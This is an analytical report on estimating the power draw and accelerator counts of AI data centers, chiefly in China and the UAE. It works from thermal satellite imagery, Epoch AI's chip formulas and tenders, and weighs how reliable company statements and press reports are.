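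A Landsat satellite records surface temperature at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat*. Each pixel covers a hectare, so the site in the example would fill about ten pixels. Roofs, roads and cooling machines would be averaged together within a pixel. If machines 20°C warmer than their surroundings cover a tenth of a pixel, the pixel is only about 2°C warmer. Landsat also takes most of its images by day, when sunlight affects surface temperature most.

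Commercial thermal images are much sharper. The British company SatVu says its camera has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters directly below the satellite, so about 800 of its pixels fit into one of Landsat's. Its chief executive compared it with Landsat and the European satellites in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026): "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." A cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters across would be less than two pixels wide, so an analyst might tell a working machine from an idle one beside it but probably couldn't examine each fan.

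SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, stopped working after a fault in December 2023, according to the European Space Agency. HotSat-2 went into orbit on March 30, 2026, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*, and began commercial service on June 29, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). The satellite records the temperature of outer surfaces and does not see through walls, despite the National's headline, so an analyst has to infer what is happening inside.

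The camera records wavelengths of 3.7 to 5 micrometers at night but only 4.5 to 5 by day, probably because sunlight reflected from the ground contaminates the shorter wavelengths. UP42's *SatVu*, a product page from an online marketplace for satellite images, lists the data as surface brightness temperature, so buyers have to correct for emissivity themselves.

Hydrosat (2026), a competitor, offers surface temperatures at 30 meters per pixel and says its error is below 2°C. That error could still be more than half of the 3 to 4°C in the example.

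### Published thermal images

Several thermal images of data centers and at least one of a cryptocurrency mine are public, but no study seems to have estimated a site's power draw in megawatts from such images and checked the result against metered data.

A poster from HAQAST (2025), a NASA program that helps outside users apply satellite data, shows the QTS Atlanta 1 data center in Landsat images from January to June 2022. The building is visibly warmer than its surroundings, which the poster presents as helpful for understanding the heat it gives off. However, a warehouse with the same roof might look just as warm by day, and the poster doesn't include that comparison. The poster also describes plans to study how the heat of several data centers changes over time. That would be a better test, because a building's roof usually stays the same while its load grows.

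The best-known image from orbit shows a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) said the heat of rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards revealed which parts of the mine were active and which were dormant. The company called this "near-real-time activity" when it released the image in December 2025, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1 took the picture, so it was at least about two years old. SatVu gave no power figure. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, it also didn't disclose which facility the image showed, so it is harder for outsiders to compare the warm areas with the operator's records.

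SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) makes broader claims, including that thermal images often show a data center starting up days or weeks before any announcement. This is plausible, but the article gives no example. It also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", although clouds block infrared light and SatVu's product description lists a cloud check for every image. UP42 displays a newer HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene, again without an estimate of its power.

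The most detailed public case comes from a drone, which can fly close enough to distinguish individual cooling modules. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, published around December 2025, reports warm cooling equipment across all the modules of Abilene's first two buildings. SynMax, which sells monitoring data, calls this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads". The images are good evidence that both buildings were giving off heat, but heat doesn't show what the chips were computing. Builders can also test cooling with electric heaters in place of servers. SynMax expects the next two buildings to show partial or intermittent heat during testing.

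SynMax lists each building at 120 MW, but it took that figure from other sources rather than calculating it from the heat. The images also don't show when Building 2 opened. SynMax cites an industry database that lists both buildings as online by July 31, 2025, almost five months before Epoch's date for full operation of Building 2. Both dates could be right if the operator switched on the first servers in July and the last in December. A drone flight on one day can't show how quickly the load grew in between.

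Thermal cameras have had clearer success with gas turbines, which are far hotter than chillers. The campaigners' count of running turbines at Colossus could support a power estimate because each turbine has a known output. An analyst could similarly count warm cooling machines, but would still have to guess the load on each one.

### From temperature to megawatts

A much larger study shows how easily an analyst can mistake a warm surface for waste heat. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the land surface warms by 2°C on average after an AI data center starts operating. According to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), the team used NASA surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024, at 500-meter resolution, for 8,472 data centers outside cities. It removed seasonal variation and compared temperatures before and after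 each opening. Most of the sites were 10 to 20 MW and older than the AI boom.

Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, argues that the concrete roofs and parking lots alone could explain the warming. Masley's calculation supports him. A 500-meter pixel covers 250,000 square meters. If buildings and pavement cover a tenth of it (25,000 square meters) and are 20°C warmer than grass by day, they raise the pixel's average temperature by 2°C without any heat from servers.

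Masley also calculates how much the waste heat could warm the surface. A 100 MW data center releases 12.5 W for every square meter within 1.6 km. Because warm air rises and disperses, he expects only 2 to 5% of that heat to reach the ground, which would warm the surface by 0.02 to 0.05°C. The study found about 1.5°C of warming at that distance.

The temperature jumped when the data centers opened, which doesn't fit this explanation well, because new roofs and pavement should have warmed the land gradually during construction. Masley says he can't explain the jump, though he suspects that the opening dates are imprecise. Server heat doesn't explain it well either, since operators usually fill their halls with servers over months or years. A comparison with new warehouses of the same size would help separate the two causes, but according to Masley the study doesn't include one.

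Marinoni and colleagues studied local warming and did not try to estimate any site's power. Anyone using their method to look for running data centers abroad could mistake a new parking lot for one.

Satellites can measure the heat output of gas flares fairly directly. The HAQAST poster describes VIIRS Nightfire, a system that monitors more than 20,000 hot sites each night and calculates their temperature, area and radiant heat. Flares stand out against the dark ground even in a coarse image because they are so hot. A square meter of surface at 1,300°C gives off about 600 times as much infrared power as one at 40°C. A data center's cooling machine, by contrast, is only slightly warmer than its surroundings and loses most of its heat through moving air.

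To test whether they can estimate a data center's power use from its temperature, researchers would need many night images of one site, readings of its electricity use at the same times, and the local wind and air temperature. An American operator could supply the electricity readings. The resulting formula might work only for sites that use the same type of cooling machine and run it the same way.

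Comparing halls within a single image is more promising, since the air temperature and wind are nearly the same for each. If the dry coolers at one hall are 10°C warmer than the air and identical ones at the next hall are only 5°C warmer, the second hall is probably shedding about half as much heat, provided the fans run at the same speed. To convert this ratio to megawatts, the analyst would need to know one hall's load from another source.

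The lack of a validated test also affects proposals to verify AI treaties. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers because the heat from computing hardware is hard to mask. They cite no trial on a concealed site, and they list pumping the heat into a large body of water as an evasion technique. A site cooled this way would have no fans to photograph, although a thermal camera might detect the warm water at the outlet.

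### Radar and night lights

Radar satellites can take images through clouds and in the dark, so they would be useful for tracking construction in cloudy regions. But there seems to be no published test of whether radar can show that a data center is running.

The same is true of images of city lights at night. The HAQAST poster uses them to map the power cuts in Houston during the winter storm of February 2021, but it uses thermal images for the data center it studies. The night-light data have a resolution of about 500 meters, so a data center's lamps would often share a pixel with its neighbors' lamps. Outdoor lamps also use about the same power whether the halls are full or empty.

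## From megawatts to accelerators

Analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, so the result depends heavily on which chip they assume. For example, 100 MW could run about 69,000 Nvidia H100s or 44,000 newer B300s, but the B300s together would do much more computing.

### Power per chip

Epoch AI uses this formula:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

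Chip power is the data-sheet figure for the chip alone. Server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking in the same server. IT overhead accounts for equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch sets IT overhead at 1.14 for every chip type, based on expert advice and an Nvidia reference design.

An H100 uses 700 W, or 1,275 W including its share of the rest of the server, so the server overhead factor is 1.82. Multiplying 1,275 W by 1.14 gives 1,454 W of IT power per chip.

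Epoch AI checked this figure against the records of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. In 2024 CoreWeave added 290 MW of capacity and about 197,000 chips, nearly all of which Epoch believes were H100s and H200s. That comes to 1,472 W per chip, about 1% more than the formula gives. The comparison holds only if CoreWeave was reporting IT power, as Epoch assumed, and if chips filled most of the new capacity.

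For most other makers' chips, Epoch has no server data and multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover both overheads. The factor comes from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200 chips. The combined factor varies even among Nvidia's chips, from 1.61 for the B300 to 2.08 for the H100. If a Huawei server had the same proportional overhead as an H100 server, using 1.74 would overstate the chip count by about 20%.

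### H100-equivalents

To compare sites with different chips, Epoch converts each count to H100-equivalents (H100e), using the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second:

H100e = chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's peak performance without sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia's data sheet lists the peak with sparsity, which is twice as high. Epoch halves that figure because, as far as it knows, most training of leading models doesn't use sparsity.

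Comparing a speed that includes sparsity with one that doesn't can double the apparent gap between American and Chinese chips. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists Nvidia's H200 at 4 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and Huawei's Ascend 950 at 1 quadrillion. The H200 figure includes sparsity. Without sparsity, the H200 does about 2 quadrillion, the same as an H100, so it is about twice as fast as the Ascend 950, not four times. Epoch AI also puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100.

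Product names can cause another factor-of-two error. Strictly, a GB200 contains two B200 chips, but companies often use the name for a single chip. SpaceX's filing lists 110,000 GB200 processors at Colossus 2 with 210 MW of power. If each processor were a pair, each B200 would have 955 W, less than the 1,200 W the chip alone needs. Epoch AI is therefore almost certainly right to count 110,000 chips rather than 220,000.

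### One hundred megawatts, three times

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,454 W | 68,800 | 1 | 68,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,258 W | 44,300 | 2.53 | 111,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,392 W | 71,800 | 0.76 | 54,600 |

The Nvidia rows use Epoch's figures for power per chip. The B300 peaks at 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so it counts as 2.53 H100s.

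The 910C's performance figure comes from a Huawei Cloud text translated in China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (2026). The text lists about 289 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second for a system of 384 chips, or 0.75 quadrillion per chip. Chips usually do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, which would put the 910C at 1.5 quadrillion, or 76% of the H100's rate. Xataka reports the same percentage.

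The 910C's power is less certain. Epoch's totals for a campus at Ulanqab imply just under 800 W per chip. The table uses 800 W and the 1.74 factor.

Estimates for Huawei's whole system suggest a higher power draw per chip. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the 384-chip system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Epoch puts that rack at about 131 kW, which implies 1,400 W per 910C. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* gives about 23 MW for 16,000 chips, which is similar per chip. If other IT equipment adds Epoch's usual 14%, each 910C needs 1,600 W, and 100 MW would power only 62,500 chips, equivalent to 47,500 H100s.

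The network may be one reason for the higher figure. Huawei's system spreads its 384 chips over 12 racks and links them through four more racks of switches, using 6,912 optical transceivers. A factor taken from a single Nvidia rack probably doesn't account for all of this equipment.

### What the unit leaves out

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic and nothing else. ChinaTalk uses the same unit for its national estimate and warns that it omits memory and software.

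Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same computing silicon, so both get the same H100e rating. But one reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second and the other at 4. The faster one would be much better at generating long answers, because this requires reading the model from memory over and over.

The choice of measure also changes how far Huawei appears to lag. Patel and colleagues estimate that its 384-chip system needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's rack for the same arithmetic, 1.9 times as much for the same memory bandwidth, and only 1.2 times as much for the same memory capacity. H100e also doesn't reflect that Huawei connects 384 chips in one high-speed group, compared with Nvidia's 72.

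Other omissions make Huawei's chips look more powerful than they are. Epoch chose an 8-bit measure because, as far as it knows, most leading training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. According to Tech Buzz China, the 910C doesn't support that format natively, so its rating is for 8-bit integers. A developer who trained in 16-bit numbers instead would get about 38% of an H100's 8-bit rate from each 910C.

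Software reduces performance further. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimate the 910C's performance at 60% of an H100's, compared with 76% on paper. If that held for every job, 100,000 910Cs would match 60,000 H100s instead of 76,000.

### Compute per megawatt

Dividing a site's H100-equivalents by its IT power gives a ratio for comparing sites. The ratios below come from Epoch AI's published totals.

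| Site | Chips | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia | 769,000 | 636 MW | 1,209 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,175 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 789 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Ascend 910C (assumed) | 123,000 | 221 MW | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |

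Colossus 2 has about 2.5 times as much computing performance per megawatt as Horinger, which matches the difference in efficiency that Patel and colleagues estimate. This match doesn't confirm which chips Horinger contains, because where Epoch has inferred the chips, its figure for performance per megawatt comes mostly from the data sheet of the chip it assumed.

Colossus 2 is better evidence because SpaceX disclosed both chips and power. The ratio is still approximate, because the filing gives the power for the latest 220,000 chips only as "over 400" megawatts. If each of them used as much power as the chips in the previous cluster, which were also GB300s, they would need 440 MW, and the ratio for the whole site would fall to about 1,120.

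The two Chinese ratios also differ by 17%, although Epoch assumes nearly the same chips at both sites. About 7% of Horinger's chips are older 910Bs, too few to explain the whole difference. Epoch does not explain the rest in either entry.

Confusing IT power with facility power produces the wrong ratio of H100e to megawatts. Epoch's April 2026 account of chip ownership lists Abilene with 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e, or 864 H100e per megawatt. The 590 MW appears to be facility power, since four buildings at Epoch's figure of 147 MW each total 588 MW. With 103 MW of IT power per building, the ratio would be 1,238 H100e per megawatt, almost exactly the current one.

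Epoch estimated CoreWeave's fleet at 781,000 H100e, then checked the estimate using the ratio of 864, which gave 734,000. A ratio of 1,238 would have given over a million. The close agreement was probably a coincidence, though the estimate may still be right, because about half of the fleet is older chips that do less computing per megawatt.

Ratios also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing performance at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Together these trends imply that the record sites' computing performance per megawatt has grown by about 40% a year.

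### Guessing which chips are inside

When an owner doesn't disclose its chips, Epoch infers them from records of what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. For example, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 uses a mix of two generations of Google chips, the TPUv6e and TPUv7, and that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s.

The ownership records are themselves estimates. Nvidia discloses roughly how much of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch divides that revenue among them using analysts' figures, then checks the result against what the companies spent on equipment. Some records depend on Epoch's data center estimates. Its figure for xAI's chips, for instance, comes from its analysis of the Colossus sites, so using that figure to identify the chips there would be circular. Epoch says it leaves such figures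 out.

The delay of one quarter is only a typical value. CoreWeave's filings suggest a delay of about that length in early 2025, but Epoch assumes it fell to around five weeks by the end of the year. CoreWeave added 260 MW in the last quarter of 2025, enough for well over 100,000 new Nvidia chips. These chips cost $30,000 or more each, so storing them for three months would have tied up billions of dollars.

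When a new generation of chips is arriving, changing the assumed delay by a few weeks can change the estimate. For 100 MW that opened during the change from H100s to B200s, an analyst could estimate either 69,000 or 121,000 H100e.

The method is weaker in China because Epoch attributes Huawei's chips to Chinese customers collectively, not to particular companies. An analyst can tell which chips were common in China at a given time, but not who had them. The natural guess for buildings that opened in late 2025 is the 910C, because SemiAnalysis forecast that 653,000 of the 805,000 Ascend chips Huawei made that year would be 910Cs.

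The chip is harder to guess for later buildings. Epoch expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be about half Ascend 950PRs, with the rest split between 910Cs and 950DTs. Newer Huawei chips don't always have more computing performance. The 950 has much less computing silicon than the 910C, probably because smaller pieces of silicon are easier to make without defects, and its peak 8-bit performance is about a third lower. According to TechNode, the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia are 950DTs, for answering users' requests. They would come to about 81,000 H100e, but an analyst who assumed they were 910Cs would estimate 122,000.

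Smuggled Nvidia chips are another problem, because ownership records can't connect them to a particular site. Epoch estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and even the lower figure is more than its estimates for Horinger and Ulanqab combined.

Analysts can't always tell the chips apart by how much power each rack uses. Nvidia's 72-chip rack draws about 131 kW, while Huawei's system averages about 34 kW per rack, so a hall full of the Nvidia racks would need far less floor space for the same power. But a rack of four ordinary eight-chip H100 servers draws about 41 kW, so a hall of smuggled H100s could look much like a hall of Huawei chips.

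### VNET's campus at Ulanqab

VNET's campus shows how much a capacity estimate can depend on a guess about chips. Epoch AI estimates that the campus's four working buildings have 221 MW of IT power. It lists ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as both owner and user of the chips, but marks both entries "speculative". It assumes the chips are Ascend 910Cs, which gives about 162,000 chips, or 123,000 H100e.

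VNET has said that the campus is for large language models and handles requests related to training. This supports the assumption that the halls hold AI chips, but it doesn't show which type. Confirming that ByteDance was the customer wouldn't show this either, since Epoch has no record of how many Huawei chips ByteDance owns.

| Assumed chips in 221 MW | H100e per MW | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|
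| Ascend 910C, at Horinger's ratio | 476 | 105,000 |
| Ascend 910C, Epoch's estimate for Ulanqab | 557 | 123,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 688 | 152,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300, at Colossus 2's ratio | 1,175 | 260,000 |

The highest estimate is more than twice Epoch's, a difference as large as the worst error Epoch considers possible in its cooling formula. The size of Epoch's error would depend heavily on which Nvidia chips the campus held. If they were all smuggled H100s, Epoch's total would be only about a fifth too low. It would be less than half the true value only if nearly all the chips were B200s or B300s.

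That seems unlikely. Filling the campus would take about 100,000 of them, worth some $4 billion at $40,000 each. By comparison, American prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending China servers worth at most $2.5 billion. Filling it with 910Cs would take 162,000, a quarter of SemiAnalysis's forecast for Huawei's production in 2025. One large customer could plausibly have bought that many, but a mixture of chips is also possible. The campus would have about 191,000 H100e if half its power went to 910Cs and half to B200s and B300s.

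Epoch's projection for Ulanqab is more doubtful. Epoch expects the site to reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, with the same ratio of H100e to megawatts as today. The increase of 265,000 H100e would take about 350,000 more 910Cs. In its study of Huawei's chips, Epoch expects the company to make only about 430,000 of them in 2026 for all its customers, and expects doing so to use up its stockpile of foreign parts.

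The later buildings are therefore more likely to hold newer Huawei chips. Epoch AI's forecast for a future building at Horinger with Ascend 950DTs works out to about 270 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, Ulanqab would reach about 254,000 H100e in 2027, a third less than the projection.

### Empty racks and ordinary servers

The chip formula assumes that AI equipment uses all of a site's IT power. In practice some racks may be empty, and others may hold ordinary servers. An analyst can allow for both:

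chips = IT power × occupancy × AI share ÷ IT power per chip

Occupancy is the share of a data center's rack space or power capacity that the operator has filled with equipment. It differs from load because a chip that is switched on but idle still counts toward occupancy. Occupancy measured by racks can also differ from occupancy measured by power. If an operator fills 76% of its racks with equipment that needs only three quarters of the power each rack could supply, occupancy is 76% by racks and 57% by power. The formula uses the power figure.

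Epoch applies a district-wide correction of 76% at Horinger but mentions no similar correction in its entry for Ulanqab. The same correction would reduce the Ulanqab estimate from 123,000 to about 93,000 H100e. Epoch may have had no local figure, and a campus with a single large customer could well be fuller than a whole district. But Epoch treats each Ulanqab building as fully operational three months after its structure was complete, and operators often take longer than that to fill a hall.

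The AI share is even harder to estimate. The IT overhead of 1.14 covers equipment that supports the AI servers, but not separate servers that run websites or store companies' files. VNET rents data center space to other companies, so some of its customers may have no AI chips. A hall with dense cooling is unlikely to be full of ordinary servers, but an operator could still put some beside the AI racks.

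If 76% of the capacity at Ulanqab were in use and ordinary servers took a fifth of that, the campus would have about 75,000 H100 equivalents if it used 910Cs, or 158,000 if it used the mix of Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. The cooling equipment outside could be the same in both cases.

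## Tenders, company statements and press reports

Documents can provide some information that images don't, such as which chips a site holds, who uses them, how full the halls are and what the owner plans to build next. But most of these documents describe plans, and the people who write them usually have something to gain from what they say.

| Document | What it can add | Motive that could bias it |
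|---|---|---|
| Investment approval | Planned chips, budget and phases | The applicant wants land, cheap power or subsidies, and a bigger project may attract more of them |
| Procurement notice (tender) | Chip type and number, buyer, delivery date | The buyer wants the best chips, whether or not anyone can supply them |
| Local-government completion notice | Owner and opening date | Officials want to impress investors and their own superiors |
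| Filing by a listed operator | Capacity, customers, occupancy | Managers want a high share price, though false figures can bring penalties |
| Press report from unnamed sources | Users and chip orders, before anyone announces them | The sources may gain from the deal or the publicity |
| Site visit | What is standing, and the equipment inside | The host chooses what visitors see, and visitors want to be invited back |

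### Chip counts from tenders

A Chinese tender can be far more specific than an estimate from cooling equipment. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, a review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers from December 2025, includes a request from a firm owned by Binhai county in Jiangsu for 48 servers with 384 H200s. That is eight chips per server, a common arrangement, so an analyst can often estimate the chip count from the server count alone.

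Analysts can check whether a plan is plausible by dividing its budget by the number of chips. In October 2025 Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology filed plans to install 128 H200 servers for China Unicom at a cost of 307 million yuan. With eight chips per server, that comes to 1,024 chips at about 300,000 yuan each, or a little over $40,000. This is a believable price for a chip and its share of the server, while a budget a tenth as large would have made the plan hard to believe.

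Other tenders are vaguer. A project in Burqin county, Xinjiang, has 1,000 servers with Chinese chips and 100 with either H100s or H200s. Beihang University in Beijing wanted to rent "H200-level" computing power, which reveals a user but not where the chips are.

The figures in one plan for a data center in Urumqi seem inconsistent. A company called Urumqi Jiangsuan proposed a center of 20,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second), with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 consumer graphics cards and 4,500 servers containing Huawei's Ascend 910C. If each Huawei server held eight chips, the 910Cs alone would supply about 27,000 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The servers may hold fewer chips, or the company may have used a different measure of performance. Either way, an analyst would get a different chip count from the petaflops than from the equipment list.

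A tender shows only what a buyer asked for. Academic papers are better evidence that someone has the chips, because researchers often name the hardware they used, but the number of chips is tiny. In one paper that Reuters found, researchers from a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai and three universities used four H200s.

### Bloomberg's desert investigation

Bloomberg News used similar documents on a much larger scale. In July 2025 Andy Lin, Mackenzie Hawkins, Colum Murphy and James Mayger published *China Wants 115,000 Nvidia Chips to Power Data Centers in the Desert*, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader*. They examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings for some three dozen data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. Together, the plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips whose sale to China required an American license. Most were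 meant for a single compound in Yiwu county.

The reporters could count chips because some applicants had specified their servers. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, a retelling of the investigation, gives the example of Nyocor, a company that planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, eight per server. Only 250 of the servers were in the first phase. The total of 115,000 is therefore what the applicants eventually hoped to install. 3DTested's figure of 80,500 chips for Yiwu is exactly 70% of 115,000, so somebody probably calculated it from a rounded percentage rather than counting the chips.

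Bloomberg's reporters found a building site outside Yiwu. According to passages of the article that skybrian posted online, they found no explanation in the documents of how the companies would get the chips, and no evidence that China had 115,000 of them or could obtain them. They also found no evidence that the smaller numbers already in the country had gone to centralized sites. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then canceled.

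People familiar with American smuggling investigations told Bloomberg they knew of no network able to bring more than 100,000 chips to one place. That is some evidence against the plan, but none of them had known about the construction in Xinjiang. Nvidia also played down the threat, arguing that smuggled products were a poor basis for an efficient data center, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Nvidia has a commercial reason to say so, since evidence of large-scale smuggling could lead to tighter export rules.

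One retelling, Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, presents a plan as a completed purchase in its headline, but the article questions whether China could get the chips.

Satellite images could test part of the plan. At Epoch's 1,454 W per H100, 115,000 chips would need about 167 MW of IT power, nearly as much as Huawei's campus at Horinger has now. Yiwu's share would be about 117 MW. If the finished halls there had cooling for only 20 MW, the plan would have shrunk or stalled. But cooling for the full 117 MW wouldn't show that the Nvidia chips had arrived, because the owners could have bought Huawei chips instead.

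Inventories compiled from Chinese documents can also mix plans with finished sites. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) lists 207 AI data centers under Chinese ownership, of which 106 were operating and 101 only announced. It counts more than 750,000 petaflops of "announced or operational" capacity and concludes that China will exceed its 2025 goal of 105,000 petaflops for AI. A total that includes unfinished sites can't show that China met the goal, though it may well have. Strider sells intelligence on foreign companies, and SCSP campaigns for American competitiveness in AI, so both have reasons to emphasize the larger number.

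### Whether the records are disappearing

Naming banned chips in a public tender can attract American investigators, so Chinese buyers have a reason to publish less. No published count seems to show whether they are publishing less. Reuters found tenders from June, July and August 2025, a filing from October, and a university notice issued the same week as its December article. So at least some buyers were still naming Nvidia chips five months after Bloomberg's investigation.

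Analysts who review the tender notices that remain can't count those that buyers withdrew or never published. They can at least save a copy of each notice when they find it, in case the buyer later withdraws it. Even a clear fall in the number of tenders for Nvidia chips would be hard to interpret, because buyers might have switched to Huawei chips or started buying privately.

### Khazna's statements about Ajman

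For Khazna's Ajman site, analysts could check company announcements against dated images. The table compares the announcements with the images that the Federation of American Scientists examined.

| Date | What Khazna said | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| October 14–15, 2024 | The project has "broken ground" and will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | The outline of the site and the start of a road |
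| April 3–21, 2025 | The "steel structures" are complete, and an "initial project phase" is due in December 2026 | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground at the eastern end (April 3) |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark foundation layer |
| August 22, 2025 | | Steelwork nearing completion, with foundations still exposed at the eastern end |
| November 13, 2025 | | A roof well under way |

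Khazna was right about breaking ground. Its claim about the steel is very hard to defend in the usual sense of the words, because builders were still working on the foundations five weeks later. The Federation suggests that the company was either optimistic or wanted construction to look further along than it was. A developer looking for tenants has an obvious reason to exaggerate its progress. In 2025 the Emirates also needed American approval to buy advanced chips, which the US Commerce Department gave in November, but no public evidence connects the April statement to the talks over that approval.

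The new opening date, December 2026, is more believable. It is 26 months after the original announcement, within the usual 18 to 30 months for such a project, and Khazna had little to gain from announcing a delay of at least 15 months. But the company didn't define the "initial project phase". If it covers only some of the 20 halls, Ajman could open on time with much less than 100 MW.

### Envision's Galaxy campus

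On August 6, 2026, Envision announced that it had brought its Galaxy campus at Ulanqab into service. Envision (2026) described a campus "designed to scale to over 2GW" that would provide a million petaflops and hold up to a million accelerators "at full build-out". The announcement didn't give the capacity of the part that was ready.

Within a day, reports dropped the qualifications. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026), a notice from a regional promotional website, announced the facility's "completion". Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, reported that the whole industrial park was complete and running. In Lu's *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China* (2026), a company spokesperson says the site "can provide" a million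 petaflops.

Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* reports that the first phase was 120 MW, although its headline gives only the 2 GW figure.

An analyst who took the million petaflops as current performance would have overestimated the site's computing capacity about eightfold. If the figure refers to 8-bit operations, it equals about 505,000 H100s. At the ratios of computing power to electrical power that Epoch's figures imply for Horinger and Ulanqab, 120 MW of Huawei chips would provide 57,000 to 67,000 H100-equivalents, even with every rack full.

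A team from SemiAnalysis visited the campus in September. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, report that Envision delivered the first 120 MW in August and that the rest was still a busy construction site. They describe four phases, all for two unnamed internet companies, with a planned total of 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027. Envision plans 3 GW of data centers in Inner Mongolia, of which Galaxy is the first.

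The visit established how much of the campus Envision had delivered, but the plans are still hard to reconcile. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 800 MW of IT power would require about 1,120 MW in total, including cooling and other losses, which is well short of Envision's 2 GW. A million Ascend 910Cs would need about 1.4 GW of IT power, which fits the 2 GW plan but not the 800 MW one. With 800 MW, the campus could run about 575,000. Envision may plan phases beyond the four, or it may be including other projects nearby.

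Sources also disagree about the first phase. Al Jazeera's open-source unit put it at about 200 MW and dated the handover to late October. If the 120 MW figure is IT power, facility power would be about 170 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, which explains only part of the difference. Al Jazeera may have included some of the second phase. Tom's Hardware reports an expected load of 240 MW for the first two phases together, which would leave 560 MW of the planned 800 MW for the last two phases.

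Envision had an interest in what the visitors wrote, and several of their charts are based partly on its data. SemiAnalysis also uses the article to advertise its own database of Chinese data centers. The description of unfinished buildings is credible because it doesn't make the owner look good and anyone with a recent image could check it. The claim that Envision built the first phase at a fifth of American costs is harder to judge, since a visitor can't see costs.

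Unlike satellites, visitors can see inside the halls, but they may see only one. Tan and colleagues describe a new power system operating in a 5 MW hall, which is about 4% of the first phase and too little to estimate how full the other halls were. They reject the common view that Inner Mongolia's data centers are empty, citing their company's data. An independent occupancy figure would be more convincing, because a firm that sells information about a market benefits when investors think the market is busy.

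### Gigawatts in the news

By late 2026, press reports and company statements had described several gigawatt-scale projects as located in or around Inner Mongolia or linked to well-known Chinese AI companies. Independent sources had confirmed very little of that capacity.

| Project | Built | Planned or only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy, Ulanqab | 120 MW | 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027, and over 2 GW eventually |
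| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW of IT power, by Epoch's estimate | 700 MW in 2027, by Epoch's projection, within a 10 GW program |
| Z.AI | Reportedly complete and partly running | About 1 GW in full use |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | No confirmed capacity | About 1 GW, including at least 160,000 Huawei chips |

The Ulanqab campus of VNET, a listed operator, is part of a program to build three gigawatt-scale clusters by 2036, according to Epoch AI. The 221 MW that Epoch considers operational is about 2% of the program's 10 GW. Epoch can check the nearer plans against satellite images, and it has found a slowdown that an analyst relying only on the company's schedule would have missed. It estimates that the first group of buildings took about a year each from land clearing to operation, while the next group is on course for about two years.

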